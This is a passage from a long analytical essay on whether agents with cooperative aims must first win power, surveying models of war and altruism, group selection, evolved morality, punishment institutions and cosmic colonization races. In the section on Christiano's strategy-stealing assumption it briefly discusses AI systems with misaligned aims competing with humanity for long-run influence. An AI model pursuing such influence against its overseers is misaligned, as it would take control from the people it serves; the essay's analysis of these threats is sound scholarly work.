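where n is the group size and λ_A measures how strongly altruists improve their group's chance of winning. Bowles usually set λ_A at 2, which means that a group with 10 percentage points more altruists than its enemy wins about 60 percent of the time. Since half of the groups in decisive wars lose, he estimated k as twice the share of deaths due to war.

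Bowles calculated this limit for three Aboriginal groups in northern Australia with recorded war deaths. He used an F_ST of 0.04, taken from a genetic study of seven groups in the same region, and an n of 26.

| Group | Deaths due to war | Highest cost altruism could have |
|---|---|---|
| Murngin | 21% | 0.133 |
| Tiwi | 10% | 0.064 |
| Anbara | 4.5% | 0.029 |

These costs are substantial. Without war, a cost of 0.03 would reduce altruists from 90 percent of a group to 10 percent in about 150 generations. Bowles also considered a warrior who has a one-in-five chance of dying in each victory, while selfish members of the winning side all survive. If war causes 14 percent of deaths, the warrior's altruism costs 0.028, which is below the formula's maximum of 0.09.

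No one can measure λ_A for prehistoric groups, but it needn't be as high as 2. With the other numbers unchanged, the warrior's behavior can spread as long as groups with a 10-point lead in altruists win at least 53 percent of wars. This result depends mainly on war, because the median F_ST among the hunter-gatherers whom Bowles considered was only 0.075. At that value, cooperation in the donation game described above would need a benefit more than 13 times its cost.

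The death rates are less certain than the algebra. Archaeologists may be more interested in publishing violent deaths, which would make the rates too high, and many early foragers didn't bury their dead. But most arrow wounds leave no mark on bone, which would make the rates too low. In *Myths About the Evolution of War*, Glowacki calls the role of war in human evolution one of the most contentious subjects in the evolutionary sciences. Bowles concluded only that group conflict may have been frequent enough to support costly altruism in many places.

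### War and large states

Bowles wrote about bands of a few dozen people. Turchin, Currie, Turner and Gavrilets applied a similar idea to empires in *War, Space, and the Evolution of Old World Complex Societies* (2013). They divided Africa and Eurasia into squares about 100 kilometers wide and simulated the period from 1500 BCE to 1500 CE. Communities could acquire "ultrasocial" traits, costly norms and institutions that let very large numbers of people cooperate. States with more of these traits were stronger. They could annex neighboring squares and sometimes impose their culture on them. Military technology, such as cavalry, spread outward from the Eurasian steppe and made war more intense.

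The simulation accounted for 65 percent of the variation in where and when large states really existed, but only 16 percent when the researchers left out the spread of military technology. A later statistical study, *Duration of agriculture and distance from the steppe* (Currie, Turchin and colleagues, 2020), found that both factors help predict where large societies arose.

This is good evidence that war helped make states large, but weaker evidence that states won those wars by cooperating, because the 2013 model assumes that ultrasocial institutions make states strong. Having more people might be enough to win. In the simulation in *A Life-Cycle Model of Human Social Groups Produces a U-Shaped Distribution*, groups that had fused came to dominate the rest, mainly by outnumbering them in battle.

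Even if large states depend on cooperation, much of that cooperation consists of paying taxes and obeying officers. A community that joins an empire may cooperate with far more people than before but have much less say in how it does so.

### A strategy that knows only friend and foe

People can cooperate with insiders and exploit everyone else without a state or even a good memory. Loux (2024), in *The Prisoners' Dilemma when Death is on the Line*, simulated a strategy called Cunning Neighbor, which always cooperates with its own group and always defects against outsiders. Players meet in random pairs and play one round. Mutual cooperation gives each player 2 points, and mutual defection gives them nothing. A defector gets 3 against a cooperator, who loses 1. Players who collect enough points have a child, and those who lose too many die.

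Five Cunning Neighbors joined 21 players who always defected, 8 who played tit-for-tat and 7 who always cooperated. By round 565 the tit-for-tat players and the cooperators were extinct. By round 1,009 Cunning Neighbors outnumbered the defectors 81 to 80, and by round 10,000 they outnumbered them 2,138 to 233 and made up 90 percent of the population. Against tit-for-tat players alone they did even better, outnumbering them 338 to 3 after 1,000 rounds.

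A tit-for-tat player has to cooperate first with each new partner and remember what that partner did. In a growing population where partners meet at random, it often loses by cooperating first and never gets a chance to respond. A Cunning Neighbor only has to recognize whether its partner belongs to the group. As its group grows, it meets more partners who cooperate with it, while two defectors who meet earn nothing.

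Loux also tried a milder strategy, Wise Neighbor, whose members share their experience of outsiders and cooperate with them unless that experience is mostly bad. It did very well against constant defectors. When some outsiders were nice and others nasty, it switched between cooperating and defecting, and Cunning Neighbor did better.

One weakness of the simulation is that nobody can fake membership. A defector who could pass as a Cunning Neighbor would get 3 points from every real one. The simulation also leaves out what happens when the strategy succeeds in two places at once. In a population of two equal groups of Cunning Neighbors, each player averages 1 point a round, since half of its partners are outsiders. If the groups recognized each other as friends, everyone would average 2. Excluding outsiders is an advantage while they are weak or trusting, but it lowers everyone's score once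 they do the same.

### Kin selection, history and culture

"Group selection" has had a bad reputation among biologists since the 1960s, when V. C. Wynne-Edwards argued that animals cooperate because cooperative groups are fitter than selfish ones. *Multilevel selection analysis of a microbial social trait* explains that this argument neglected competition inside each group, where individuals who give up some of their own fitness to cooperate tend to lose. Modern versions include competition both between and within groups, as the Price equation does.

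Stuart West, Ashleigh Griffin and Andy Gardner argued in 2007 that these modern versions are mathematically equivalent to kin selection, Hamilton's theory that altruism spreads when its benefits go to those who tend to carry the same genes. Hamilton's rule gives the condition as rb > c, where r is relatedness, b is the benefit to the recipient and c is the altruist's loss. In the two-group example, the average cooperator belongs to a group that is 68 percent cooperators, and the average defector to one that is 32 percent cooperators, so r is the difference, 0.36. Cooperators therefore receive 0.36 × 3, or 1.08, more points of help than defectors do, and lose 1 point by helping. Without including competition between groups, the calculation puts them 0.08 points ahead, which is exactly the gap between 2.04 and 1.96.

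Traulsen and Nowak presented group selection as a distinct process. In *Group selection and kin selection*, Lehmann, Keller and colleagues (2007) replied by deriving all of Traulsen and Nowak's results from kin selection theory.

The proof hasn't ended the argument. Jonathan Birch, a philosopher of biology, observes in *Are kin and group selection rivals or friends?* that it shows only that two statistical methods agree, and leaves open what causes what. The biologist David Sloan Wilson, a longtime defender of group selection, is more relaxed. In *Master Class*, which introduces a conversation with Birch, he compares the two camps to people who speak one language each and find the other side confusing. The choice of method hardly matters for a cooperation-seeking agent, because on either account cooperation spreads when most of its benefits reach other cooperators.

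Pinker (2012), in *The False Allure of Group Selection*, makes objections that the equivalence doesn't answer. He wants to reserve "natural selection" for things that copy themselves many times with blind errors. The Roman Empire grew, and its leaders designed its institutions. It didn't leave a long line of descendant empires, each slightly different from its parent. Pinker thinks that calling this selection adds nothing to what historians already say, that some societies had what they needed to expand.

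Pinker's objection to the vocabulary doesn't affect premise 4, because cooperative societies could outcompete others whatever we call the process. But he is right that, unlike a handful of conquests, natural selection can accumulate small improvements over thousands of generations, so we have less reason to expect the surviving empires to be well adapted to anything.

Pinker also doubts that people evolved to sacrifice themselves for their groups. A man might join a raid with a one-in-ten chance of dying if it offered an even chance of capturing extra wives, but he would be gambling for his own benefit. Pinker expects selection to work against a tendency to volunteer for certain death, and to favor people who praise self-sacrifice and get others to sacrifice themselves. When soldiers accept near-certain death, he would look for an explanation in conscription, rewards or manipulation.

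If he is right, some groups that seem to have gained power through cooperation were in fact made to obey by people who already had power. The fighters in Choi and Bowles's model are all volunteers, and their groups have no chiefs. An army of conscripts could defeat them even if none of the conscripts were altruists.

Wilson replies in *Reaching a New Plateau for the Acceptance of Multilevel Selection* (2017), where he argues that cultural norms and conformity make people similar to others in their group and very different from people in other groups. War can then turn even small differences between groups into large differences in survival. He adds that the equivalence with kin selection may not extend to culture. In *Human Cultures are Primarily Adaptive at the Group Level*, Wilson (2013) reports that four groups of researchers agreed with the claim in the title. The anthropologist Joseph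 Henrich's reply to Pinker, *Too late*, also defends models of cultural group selection as already useful.

If conformity turned the two groups of 80 and 20 percent cooperators into groups of 95 and 5 percent, F_ST would rise from 0.36 to 0.81, and cooperation would spread whenever its benefit was more than about 1.23 times its cost. People can also adopt the customs of a conqueror or a richer neighbor without anyone dying. But conformity preserves whatever norm a group has, including a norm of plundering outsiders, which can also help a group win.

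### Ants, cattle and symbiosis

Some people claim more broadly that the world has selected for cooperation more strongly than for seeking power. One argument for this uses biomass, the total weight of living matter in a species or group of species, as a rough measure of power. Animals make up less than 1 percent of the world's biomass, and most of the rest is plants, bacteria and fungi, which do not plan. Even among animals, the most successful are the best cooperators. Humans and their livestock make up nearly all the biomass of large land animals. Ants and termites account for about 2 percent of insect species but, on common estimates, more than half of insect biomass.

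Ant colonies succeed because thousands or millions of ants work together, even though ants can't plan. Humans do plan, but no individual could have invented language, mathematics or science, which people developed together over many centuries. If powerful species are mostly cooperative ones, perhaps an agent that cooperates well will become powerful without trying to.

Biomass is a poor measure of the relevant kind of power, though. Cattle have a great deal of biomass but no control over what happens to them. They are evolutionarily fit because humans breed so many of them. A cooperation-seeking agent that multiplied under conditions set by a rival would be in a similar position.

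Cells cooperate inside bodies, ants inside colonies and people inside tribes, but these groups compete with others of their kind, often violently. Cooperation among the members may have evolved because of that competition, as it does in Choi and Bowles's model. The examples don't show how to get groups to cooperate with each other, which should worry anyone who hopes cooperation will spread to everyone.

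Symbiosis is the best counterexample. Plants feed the fungi on their roots and receive minerals in return, although they belong to different kingdoms and have no shared colony to defend. But each can supply something the other can't easily make, so neither would gain much by replacing its partner, whereas two tribes that want the same valley have less to offer each other.

Cooperation between groups should also be easier if they can communicate, make binding commitments, and hurt but not destroy each other. The last condition resembles the one for reciprocity in a repeated game, where a defector has to face its victim again, because a group that can wipe out its neighbors in one war won't have to face them afterward.

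## Whether good aims survive a struggle for power

A group that fights its neighbors in order to cooperate with them later has to win and still want to cooperate afterward. Premise 5 is that good aims survive the gaining of power. They might not if the agents who hold them lose to rivals with fewer scruples, or win but no longer want what they wanted at the start.

### Selection on what agents want

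Most of the models so far treat a player as a fixed strategy, so they can't separate what the player wants from what it does. Some economists instead give each agent a preference and let it choose its own moves. The agents' scores then determine how common each preference becomes.

Alger and Weibull (2013), in *Homo Moralis*, studied agents who meet in pairs and can't see each other's preferences. They found that a mixture of selfishness and morality is evolutionarily stable. The moral part considers what would happen if the other player did the same thing. An agent that plays x against an opponent who plays y values the outcome at

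$$u = (1-\kappa)\,\pi(x,y) + \kappa\,\pi(x,x)$$

Here π(x, y) is the agent's actual score, and π(x, x) is what it would score if the opponent also played x. The degree of morality, κ, runs from 0 for a selfish agent to 1 for one that always does what would be best if everyone did it.

In the donation game, the agent gives up c points by cooperating, and mutual cooperation would bring it b − c points. It weights the loss by 1 − κ and the gain by κ, so cooperating is worth κ(b − c) − (1 − κ)c = κb − c more to it than defecting. It therefore cooperates when κ > c/b, even with an opponent it expects to defect. With b = 3 and c = 1, κ must be above one third.

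The stable type's degree of morality, κ, equals σ, the chance that a member of a very rare type meets its own kind instead of someone from the majority. If people meet at random, σ is 0 and selfishness is stable. If they deal mostly with relatives, neighbors or people of the same religion, σ is higher.

Suppose everyone cooperates and σ is 0.5. A few selfish newcomers would meet each other half the time and average 1.5 points, while the cooperators average 2. If σ is only 0.2, the newcomers average 2.4 and spread. The stable κ is then 0.2, which is too low to make anyone cooperate in this game, so selection can preserve moral concern that has no effect on what people do.

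Moral concern has a more gradual effect when people can choose how much to give. In one game in the 2012 working version of Alger and Weibull's *Homo Moralis*, each unit that either player contributes gives both of them 1 point, and a player who contributes x units loses x²/2 points. An agent then contributes 1 + κ units. With σ at 0.5, the stable type contributes 1.5 units and scores 1.875. An agent can do worse than this by being too generous as well as by being too selfish. A rare selfish type contributes 1 unit, a rare fully moral type contributes 2, and both score 1.75.

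A struggle for power may change those surroundings. Someone who mostly deals with friends and family often meets people with similar aims, but gaining power usually means dealing with rivals. If σ falls from 0.5 to 0.2 during the struggle, the moral concern that was advantageous among friends and family no longer is.

A power-first agent can behave exactly like its rivals until it has won, so its good aim doesn't put it at a disadvantage during the struggle. But selection doesn't maintain the aim either. Alger and Weibull point out that no type can be stable against every newcomer, because some newcomers behave just as the majority does and get the same scores. Until one of them wins, selection favors neither an agent that plans to cooperate after winning nor one that plans to keep exploiting others. If a lineage has a 1 percent chance of losing the aim in each generation and never regains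 it, only about 37 percent of lineages will still have it after 100 generations.

### When others can see the motive

These results change if agents can tell what others want. In *What to maximize if you must*, Heifetz, Shannon and Spiegel (2007) proved that in almost every game, an agent can do better by wanting something slightly different from its own payoff, if its opponents know what it wants. Which aim helps depends on the game.

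The two firms from the earlier example show why. The price was 12 minus total sales, and each firm sold 4 units and made a profit of 16. Suppose one firm cares only about how far its profit exceeds its rival's. It sells 6 units whatever the rival does. A rival that knows this maximizes its own profit by selling only 3. The price is then 3, so the spiteful firm makes 18 and its rival 9. If the rival didn't know and kept selling 4, the spiteful firm would make only 12.

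A small change in aims directly reduces an agent's payoff very little. A firm that sells 4.1 units instead of 4 loses 0.01 in profit if its rival doesn't react. If the rival responds by cutting its own sales by 0.05, the firm gains about 0.2. Heifetz and colleagues show that this pattern is general, because a slight departure from the best move directly lowers the player's payoff by a negligible amount, while its effect on the opponent usually isn't negligible.

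Altruism can benefit the altruist for the same reason. Suppose two partners each choose how much to work on a joint project. Each one's score is the total amount of work plus half the product of the two amounts, minus half the square of its own amount. Two selfish partners do 2 units each and get 4 points each. If one values the other's points 0.6 times as much as its own, and the other knows it, the altruist does 4 units and its partner does 3. The altruist then gets 5 points instead of 4, although its partner gets 8.5. If the altruist's motive is secret, its partner does only 2 units and the altruist gets 3.28 points.

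An agent that intends to cooperate only after it has power gives up the advantage of being known as cooperative, because it withholds the behavior that would make others believe in its good motives. It could announce its plans, but an agent that meant to keep exploiting everyone would make the same announcement.

An agent might also delegate the struggle for power. Heifetz and colleagues point out that players can generally gain by hiring delegates whose preferences differ from their own. For example, a firm's owners could raise their profit from 16 to 18 by appointing a manager known to care only about beating the competition. If its rival did the same, neither firm would make a profit. A cooperation-seeking group could likewise choose a ruthless leader for the duration of a conflict, but that leader would hold power when the conflict ended.

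### Copying a rival's strategy

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, proposed the strategy-stealing assumption while thinking about AI systems whose aims conflict with people's. He assumed that for any strategy such a system could use to influence the distant future, a similarly sized group of people could find an analogous strategy that gives them about as much influence. The influence has to be "flexible," meaning that its holders can decide later what to do with it, which makes seeking it close to a power-first policy.

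Suppose people control 99 percent of the world's resources and an AI system with other aims controls 1 percent. People could divide into 99 groups, each with as many resources as the AI system and pursuing influence as effectively as it does. All 100 competitors would then be in identical positions, so each could expect 1 percent of the future, and people could expect 99 percent in total. They might do even better by working together.

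The symmetry argument assumes that the total to be divided is fixed and that competitors' aims don't affect how well they compete. Under these assumptions, agents can expect only to keep their existing shares, so a cooperation-seeking agent that starts with 1 percent of the resources can expect to end with 1 percent. Good aims are therefore no handicap, but the argument doesn't show that they will prevail.

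The strategy-stealing assumption takes its name from game theory. In some symmetrical games where an extra move never hurts, the second player can't have a sure way to win, because the first player could make any opening move and then use the same strategy. The assumption requires only that a good agent could have used a rival's strategy itself, not that it watch the rival and copy it. Copying would often come too late, since an agent that waits to see a surprise attack may not survive to imitate it. But many good agents would refuse to make such an attack even if they could.

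Christiano listed eleven ways the assumption could fail. He thought the most important was that people might learn to build powerful AI systems without learning to give them the right aims. Only someone with the wrong aims could then use the strategy of building one. Institutions could have a similar problem, because an organization that pursues something easy to measure may run better than one that pursues something vague.

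Some aims also create weaknesses. People want to stay alive, so an opponent that doesn't need food or clean air can threaten them with an engineered plague. If an AI system is supposed to do whatever one person wants, a rival can try to manipulate that person. People could protect themselves from manipulation by refusing to talk to outsiders, but most would hate to live that way. A simple ideology may also spread more easily than a complicated set of values, and its followers may agree more easily on what to do.

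Other failures come from threats and risk-taking. Suppose 99 percent of agents want X and 1 percent want Y. The minority might threaten to destroy the world unless it gets half of everything, and the majority can't make an equally effective threat if it has much more to lose. An agent that cares little whether the world survives can also use dangerous technology that others avoid.

The failure closest to premise 5 is that values change from one generation to the next. A sixteenth-century noble with specific wishes for the future had little hope that people today would carry them out, however much power the noble's family kept. Christiano worried less about this than about AI systems with the wrong aims, partly because he felt that each generation should give way to the next. A family that sought power for a specific purpose might worry about it more than he did.

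Christiano thought the assumption was plausible enough to use as a starting point, but his list of exceptions persuaded some readers that it was mostly false. The exceptions imply that a cooperation-seeking agent's aims are least likely to handicap it if it has nothing fragile to protect, can coordinate as well as its rivals and faces nobody willing to risk ruin.

### Aims that are a handicap in themselves

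The two problems Carlsmith separates call for different remedies. Coordination might end a race that leaves everyone worse off, especially if better technology lets rivals make commitments they can't break, but coordination doesn't help against a rival that likes the race.

Carlsmith calls the extreme case a "locust," an agent that wants only to expand and consume resources as fast as possible. Most agents want resources to do something with them. A locust would burn an entire galaxy to reach the next one 1 percent faster, while an agent that wanted the galaxy for its inhabitants would not. Over a billion light-years, being 1 percent faster would put the locust 10 million light-years ahead, about four times the distance to the Andromeda galaxy.

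A good agent may also have milder handicaps, such as refusing to lie or steal, or taking time to think about whether its plans are wrong. It may use resources to keep its aims from changing, while a rival that doesn't mind what its successors want can use those resources elsewhere. Carlsmith also describes pressure on the aims themselves. An agent that comes to value power as an end may have an advantage over one that values it only as a means, so selection can gradually turn power from a means into an end.

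His answer is to constrain competition, either by preventing locust-like values from arising or by keeping anyone who has them from becoming strong. He thinks the best futures would require a good deal of this constraint, but that the necessary controls could themselves be dangerous. If he is right, good aims survive because somebody limits the competition rather than because they compete well.

Carlsmith concedes that the locust is a convenient example, since he could choose from all possible values the ones that do best against good agents. Real rivals may never include a locust. They may also be stronger in different settings, as a shark beats a gorilla in water but loses on land. A commenter on the talk estimated about an 80 percent chance that defense is easier than attack in space, and concluded that leaving locusts alone might lose only around 20 percent of the future's value. Nobody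 has evidence that could settle these estimates, but a rival's faster growth matters less if it can't take what others already hold.

### Giving way to avoid disaster

Wei Dai, a computer engineer, devised a small game to show that good agents can lose influence even if they are perfectly rational and have no rules against ruthless behavior. The game has two players, A and B, and at most one can win. A values its own victory at 3 and B's at 2, while B values its own victory at 3 and A's at 0. Both assign 0 to the outcome where neither wins.

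A moves first and can press a button that gives it a 60 percent chance of winning and a 40 percent chance that both lose. It can also surrender, so that B wins, or pass the button to B, who then has the same options. If both pass, each has a 50 percent chance of winning.

B would press if it got the button, because pressing is worth 0.6 × 3, or 1.8, and passing is worth 1.5. A can work this out before it moves:

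| A's choice | What happens | Value to A |
|---|---|---|
| Press | A wins 60% of the time, otherwise both lose | 1.8 |
| Pass | B presses and wins 60% of the time, otherwise both lose | 1.2 |
| Surrender | B wins | 2 |

A surrenders because it cares about what B's victory is worth, so it has no chance of winning. If A were as selfish as B, surrendering and passing would both be worth 0 to it, so it would press and win 60 percent of the time.

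Giving way is not a mistake for A, though, which gets 2 instead of 1.8 while B gets 3. A gives way only because it thinks B's victory is two thirds as good as its own, and it would press if it thought B's victory less than 60 percent as good. So in this game, good agents lose power mainly to rivals whose victory they find acceptable. That helps little if an agent wanted to stay around to cooperate, and if such contests recur, power will tend to go to the players who care least about others.

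The symmetry argument fails here because the total isn't fixed. The two players' values add up to 3 if A wins, 5 if B wins and 0 if both lose. Ryan Greenblatt, another AI safety researcher, thinks the real contest could be much closer to fixed-sum. He argues that if people had almost completely solved the problem of giving AI systems the right aims, those who care mostly about long-run resources would be dividing a nearly constant amount. He makes a few exceptions, such as a physical process that could destroy everything within reach. He also grants that keeping up might require aggressive or unpleasant steps, such as living in a bunker with little exposure to outside ideas.

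Greenblatt expects negotiation to be fairly easy as well, because he doubts that many competitors would be anything like locusts. Dai replies that easy negotiation isn't enough. In the button game, nobody takes a risk and no other outcome would be better for both players, yet the more altruistic player still ends up without power. If some parties can credibly threaten a disaster and others can't, a peaceful agreement will favor those who can.

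### Burning resources to get ahead

Dai's other game concerns waste. Two players each own half of one galaxy and compete for a second. Each burns some of what it owns to reach the new galaxy, and they divide that galaxy in proportion to what they burned. If A burns c_A and B burns c_B, A ends up with

$$0.5 - c_A + \frac{c_A}{c_A + c_B}$$

A will keep burning until one more unit brings in one unit of the new galaxy, which happens when c_B/(c_A + c_B)² = 1. B reasons the same way, so each burns 0.25 of a galaxy, half of what it started with, and ends up with 0.75. If they had agreed to split the new galaxy and burn almost nothing, each would have had almost a full one. The waste grows with the number of players. Ten players who each own a tenth of the first galaxy would burn 90 percent of it between them.

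Two such players have good reason to make an agreement, but one of them might be a locust that burns its entire half. The other player's best response is to burn about 0.21 of the old galaxy, which leaves it with 0.29. It also gets 29 percent of the new galaxy, for a total of 0.59. The locust gets the other 71 percent and would refuse any treaty because it wants to burn resources. In this game, an agent that wants to use resources for something loses territory as well as wealth.

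Greenblatt's main objection is to the assumption that burning twice as much wins twice as much. He thinks a tiny fraction of a civilization's resources could launch an enormous number of probes at close to the highest possible speed, so burning more would hardly help. Under the formula, if doubling what a player burns raised its share relative to the other player's by only 7 percent, each player would burn 5 percent of what it owns instead of 50.

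Speed does have sharply diminishing returns. A probe needs about 3.5 times as much energy to travel at 99.9 percent of the speed of light as at 99 percent. On a trip of a billion light-years, the faster probe arrives 9 million years sooner. Reaching 99.99 percent takes more than three times as much energy as 99.9 percent and saves less than another million years. Dai accepts that going faster may stop being worthwhile at some point, but says that players could still gain by sending more ships, including warships. Greenblatt says he isn't very confident and hasn't studied the question closely.

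Both men are arguing about an idea from the economist Robin Hanson. In *Burning the Cosmic Commons* (1998), Hanson imagined colonists who land at a star, build up resources and send "seeds" to other stars. Nobody can enforce property rights over an empty star, so whoever arrives first gets it. Colonists want different things, and each colony decides for itself how to behave.

If this goes on long enough, selection determines who is at the frontier, and colonists who stop to enjoy a star fall behind, whatever their reasons. If frontier colonies each produced more than one successful new colony, slightly faster colonists could lose some of their seeds and still pull ahead without dying out. Someone will eventually do this, and the process continues until each frontier colony leaves only one successor on average, however many seeds it launches.

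Hanson's paper predicts that the colonists would leave "vast unused resources" behind, because anyone who fell behind in the race would hurry to catch up instead of starting long projects. A later critic observed that Hanson's papers never estimate how much the race would burn, and that the model is compatible with losing less than a millionth of the resources. The critic had thought Hanson was probably right about the waste, but lowered the odds to about 30 percent after studying the question.

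Selection also seems to need many generations to have a large effect. If two kinds of colonist start out equally common and one leaves 10 percent more descendants in each generation, that kind is nearly 14,000 times as common as the other after 100 generations, but only 1.2 times as common after two. *Space races* points out that Hanson's colonists travel short distances and so go through many generations, while settlers who travel very long distances go through few. *Relativistic Colonization* cites an argument by Armstrong and Sandberg that a single solar system could supply enough material and energy to send a probe directly to every reachable galaxy. In that case, the aims of whoever launched the probes might hardly change.

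Dai had also asked in 1998 whether the pressure would apply only at the borders between regions, leaving the interiors almost untouched. Hanson doubted that the interiors would stay that way for very long. In *Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier*, Hanson (2008) wrote that the mixture of "personalities" among our descendants would depend on how strongly they coordinate during a crucial period. Premise 5 therefore depends partly on premise 6, because aims are safest where someone can enforce rules.

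### The patient colonist

The strongest case for a power-first policy also comes from this debate. Good colonists could travel as fast as locusts and wait until they had reached the most distant galaxies available before building happy societies. A probe would only have to carry the extra instruction to do this. If that slowed it by one part in a trillion, it would fall behind by a hundredth of a light-year over 10 billion light-years, which would matter far less than ordinary accidents such as collisions with dust.

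The plan works because the expansion of the universe puts most galaxies permanently out of reach, which ends the race and limits how much even the fastest locust can gain from a tiny advantage. If the race went on forever, any difference in speed would eventually decide the outcome. The plan also requires the instruction to survive. Computers can compare several copies of a file and correct the errors, which makes accidental changes far rarer than genetic mutations.

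Hanson has agreed that such colonists could keep much of what they settled if they first competed as aggressively as everyone else. He thought this would take great foresight and self-control. Supporters of the plan reply that it is easier to program self-control into a probe than to find a person who has it.

Few struggles on Earth have a known end, and people can't compare their intentions with a saved copy of their earlier ones. A ruler who plans to share power "after the war" also has to decide when the war is over. There may always be another rival, and each delay can seem reasonable to someone who sincerely intends to stop.

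### Whether power changes people

Psychologists have tested this by giving people power at random, which separates the effects of having power from the traits of people who seek it. In David Kipnis's experiment *Does power corrupt?* (1972), students supervised workers who, unknown to them, were fictitious. Some students could raise or cut the workers' pay and fire them, while others could only use persuasion. Those with these powers tried to influence the workers more often, thought less of their work and kept more distance from them.

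Bendahan, Zehnder and colleagues ran experiments with real money in *Leader corruption depends on power and testosterone* (2015). A leader decided how much to pay followers and could choose options that gave the leader more but reduced the group's total. Leaders with more followers, or with more such options, were more likely to enrich themselves. In a second experiment, honest people made fewer of these choices at first, but over time their honesty did not protect them from the effect of power. This is fairly direct evidence against premise 5, at least for people whom nobody can hold to account.

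Power doesn't affect everyone in the same way, however. For *Relationship orientation as a moderator of the effects of social power* (2001), Chen, Lee-Chai and Bargh gave some people a subtle sense of power by seating them in a professor's chair, then let them divide tedious exercises with someone else. In the professor's chair, people who usually pay attention to others' needs took more of the work, while those who usually keep track of what others owe them took less. Power seemed to let both groups act on what they already wanted.

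Experiments in which power made some people more generous are limited evidence that it would do the same to a cooperation-seeking agent. Sitting in a comfortable chair for a few minutes is very different from governing, and psychologists have had trouble replicating many experiments that rely on such subtle cues. Bendahan and colleagues gave people actual control over money, so their results are more relevant, but those leaders also held power only briefly. No experiment has tested whether people keep their promises after spending twenty years defeating rivals.

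### Who rises within an organization

An organization can lose its original aims even if none of its members change theirs. Suppose half of its recruits care most about its mission, the other half care most about their careers, and there are five levels of promotion. If careerists are twice as likely to be promoted at each level, only 3 percent of the people at the top will care most about the mission. If careerists are 10 percent more likely to be promoted at each level, the figure is 38 percent.

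Ruthless people may not have even that much of an advantage. In *People with disagreeable personalities (selfish, combative, and manipulative) do not have an advantage in pursuing power at work* (2020), Anderson, Sharps and colleagues measured the personalities of university and business students and, more than a decade later, how much power they had at work. The selfish and combative students had gained no more power than the others, because their worse relationships with colleagues canceled out the benefit of their aggression. They had gained no less power either, so these workplaces did not screen them out.

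The study is reassuring about one kind of selection, but a pleasant manager can still care more about promotion than about what the organization is for. In *Political Parties* (1911), the sociologist Robert Michels argued that this had happened to the socialist parties of Europe, especially in Germany. They had built large organizations to win power for the workers. Running those organizations took full-time officials, who came to depend on them for income and status and became reluctant to risk them for the original cause. Michels thought every large organization would end up under the control of a few leaders, and he called this the iron law of oligarchy. (He later joined Mussolini's party.)

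The law has exceptions. *Union Democracy* (Lipset, Trow and Coleman, 1956) describes an American printers' union in which two rival parties regularly replaced each other through elections. Its leaders could not rely on staying in power, and those who lost an election could go back to a well-paid trade. Because members could replace their leaders, they didn't have to trust that the leaders' aims would survive years in office.

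## Punishment, alliances and central authority

Elections protected the printers from their own leaders. According to premise 6, competitors in a struggle for power have no such protection, because nobody can leave the contest and nobody enforces rules. If somebody reliably punished exploiters, a cooperation-seeking agent would not need to be stronger than them. But punishing takes resources, and anyone who can punish also has power.

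### Who pays for punishment

Economists study the cost of punishment with public goods games, in which several players choose whether to contribute to a common project. In *Social learning promotes institutions for governing the commons*, Sigmund, De Silva and colleagues (2011) simulated groups of five in which each player could contribute 1 unit. The game triples each contribution and divides it equally among the other four players. If everyone contributes, each player gains a net 2 units. If one player defects, that player gains 3 and the others gain 1.25 each.

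Under peer punishment, players fine defectors themselves. Each fine takes 0.7 units from the defector and costs the punisher 0.7.

| | All four contributors punish | Three punish and one does not |
|---|---|---|
| Defector | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| Each punisher | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| Contributor who does not punish | none present | 1.25 |

The highest payoff goes to the contributor who leaves the punishing to others, which economists call second-order free riding. The fines still give the defector a reason to contribute, because it would then get 2 units. But the defector now outscores the punishers, so players who copied the more successful members of this group would stop punishing. Selection therefore works against cooperation here, even though the incentive favors it.

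Punishers could also fine the free riders who contribute but never punish, but they can't always identify them. When everyone contributes, nobody has to punish, so a player who never would looks the same as one who is ready to. Players who would never punish can become common by chance, and then defectors return. Peer punishment is still fairly stable in the model, because punishers lose nothing while everyone contributes. With 100 players who always copy higher scorers and rarely experiment, punishers make up about 94 percent of the population in the long run.

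Punishers get that far only because players may stay out of the game and earn 1 unit alone. A lone punisher among four defectors loses 3.8 units while each defector keeps 0.05, so punishers can't displace defectors directly. But defectors earn nothing when they meet only one another, so players who stay out replace them. A few contributors can then earn 2 units each by working together, and punishers can spread among the contributors. When Sigmund and colleagues made everyone play, defectors took over permanently. The option to stay out protected those who used it and also allowed punishment to begin.

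Power-seekers can punish too. *Second-order freeriding on antisocial punishment restores the effectiveness of prosocial punishment* (2017) describes a simulation in which some defectors punished cooperators. Other defectors, who punished no one, formed a layer around the punishing cooperators and shielded them. This protection depended on who lived next to whom, so it isn't guaranteed elsewhere.

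### Paying for an enforcer

In pool punishment, players pay into a fund before the game starts, much as taxpayers pay for a police force. In the same example, each pays 0.7 units. If everyone contributes, each ends up with 1.3 units instead of 2, so enforcement takes 35 percent of their income even when there is nobody to punish.

Everyone can see who has paid into the fund. If the fund fines non-payers as heavily as defectors, a player who contributes to the project alongside four payers, but not to the fund, ends up with −0.8 units instead of 2. When peer-punishers and pool-punishers compete and only defectors are fined, peer-punishers make up about 95 percent of the population and pool-punishers less than 1 percent. When non-payers are fined too, pool-punishers take over completely, which leaves everyone poorer but stops cooperation from breaking down.

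*Sustainable institutionalized punishment requires elimination of second-order free-riders* (2012) reaches a similar result for structured populations, where players don't mix at random. People also seem to accept this arrangement. In *An economic experiment reveals that humans prefer pool punishment*, Traulsen, Röhl and Milinski (2012) found that most participants chose the fund when it also punished those who didn't pay, "stably trapping each other" in it.

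Agents that exploit others do worse under this system. A defector among four payers keeps 0.2 units, while each member of a group in which everyone pays keeps 1.3. The payers also keep contributing while they build the power to punish, which is further evidence against premise 4. In the model, however, a fine hurts everyone equally, and nobody can grow rich enough to ignore it.

Sigmund and colleagues leave open who polices the central authority. *Corruption Drives the Emergence of Civil Society* (2013) uses a similar model but lets defectors bribe the authority, and central punishment then stops working. A weaker authority does better because it leaves room for ordinary players to punish defectors themselves.

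### Alliances, and avoiding the strong

A defensive alliance works like peer punishment between groups. Suppose a conqueror is as strong as four tribes, and ten tribes have promised to defend one another. It takes five tribes to outmatch the conqueror, so a tribe under attack needs help from at least four of the other nine. If each of the nine has a 60 percent chance of keeping its promise, independently of the others, there is a 90 percent chance that enough will come. If each has a 30 percent chance, that falls to 27 percent. A conqueror with as much to lose as to gain would attack in the second case but not the first.

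The allies who fight bear the losses, so those who stay home, as Schmookler expected some to do, are again second-order free riders. The Avengers in the forum simulation always came, but only because their strategy required it. Real allies also watch each other. A tribe has more reason to come if it expects the rest to come, so a few early refusals might break the alliance.

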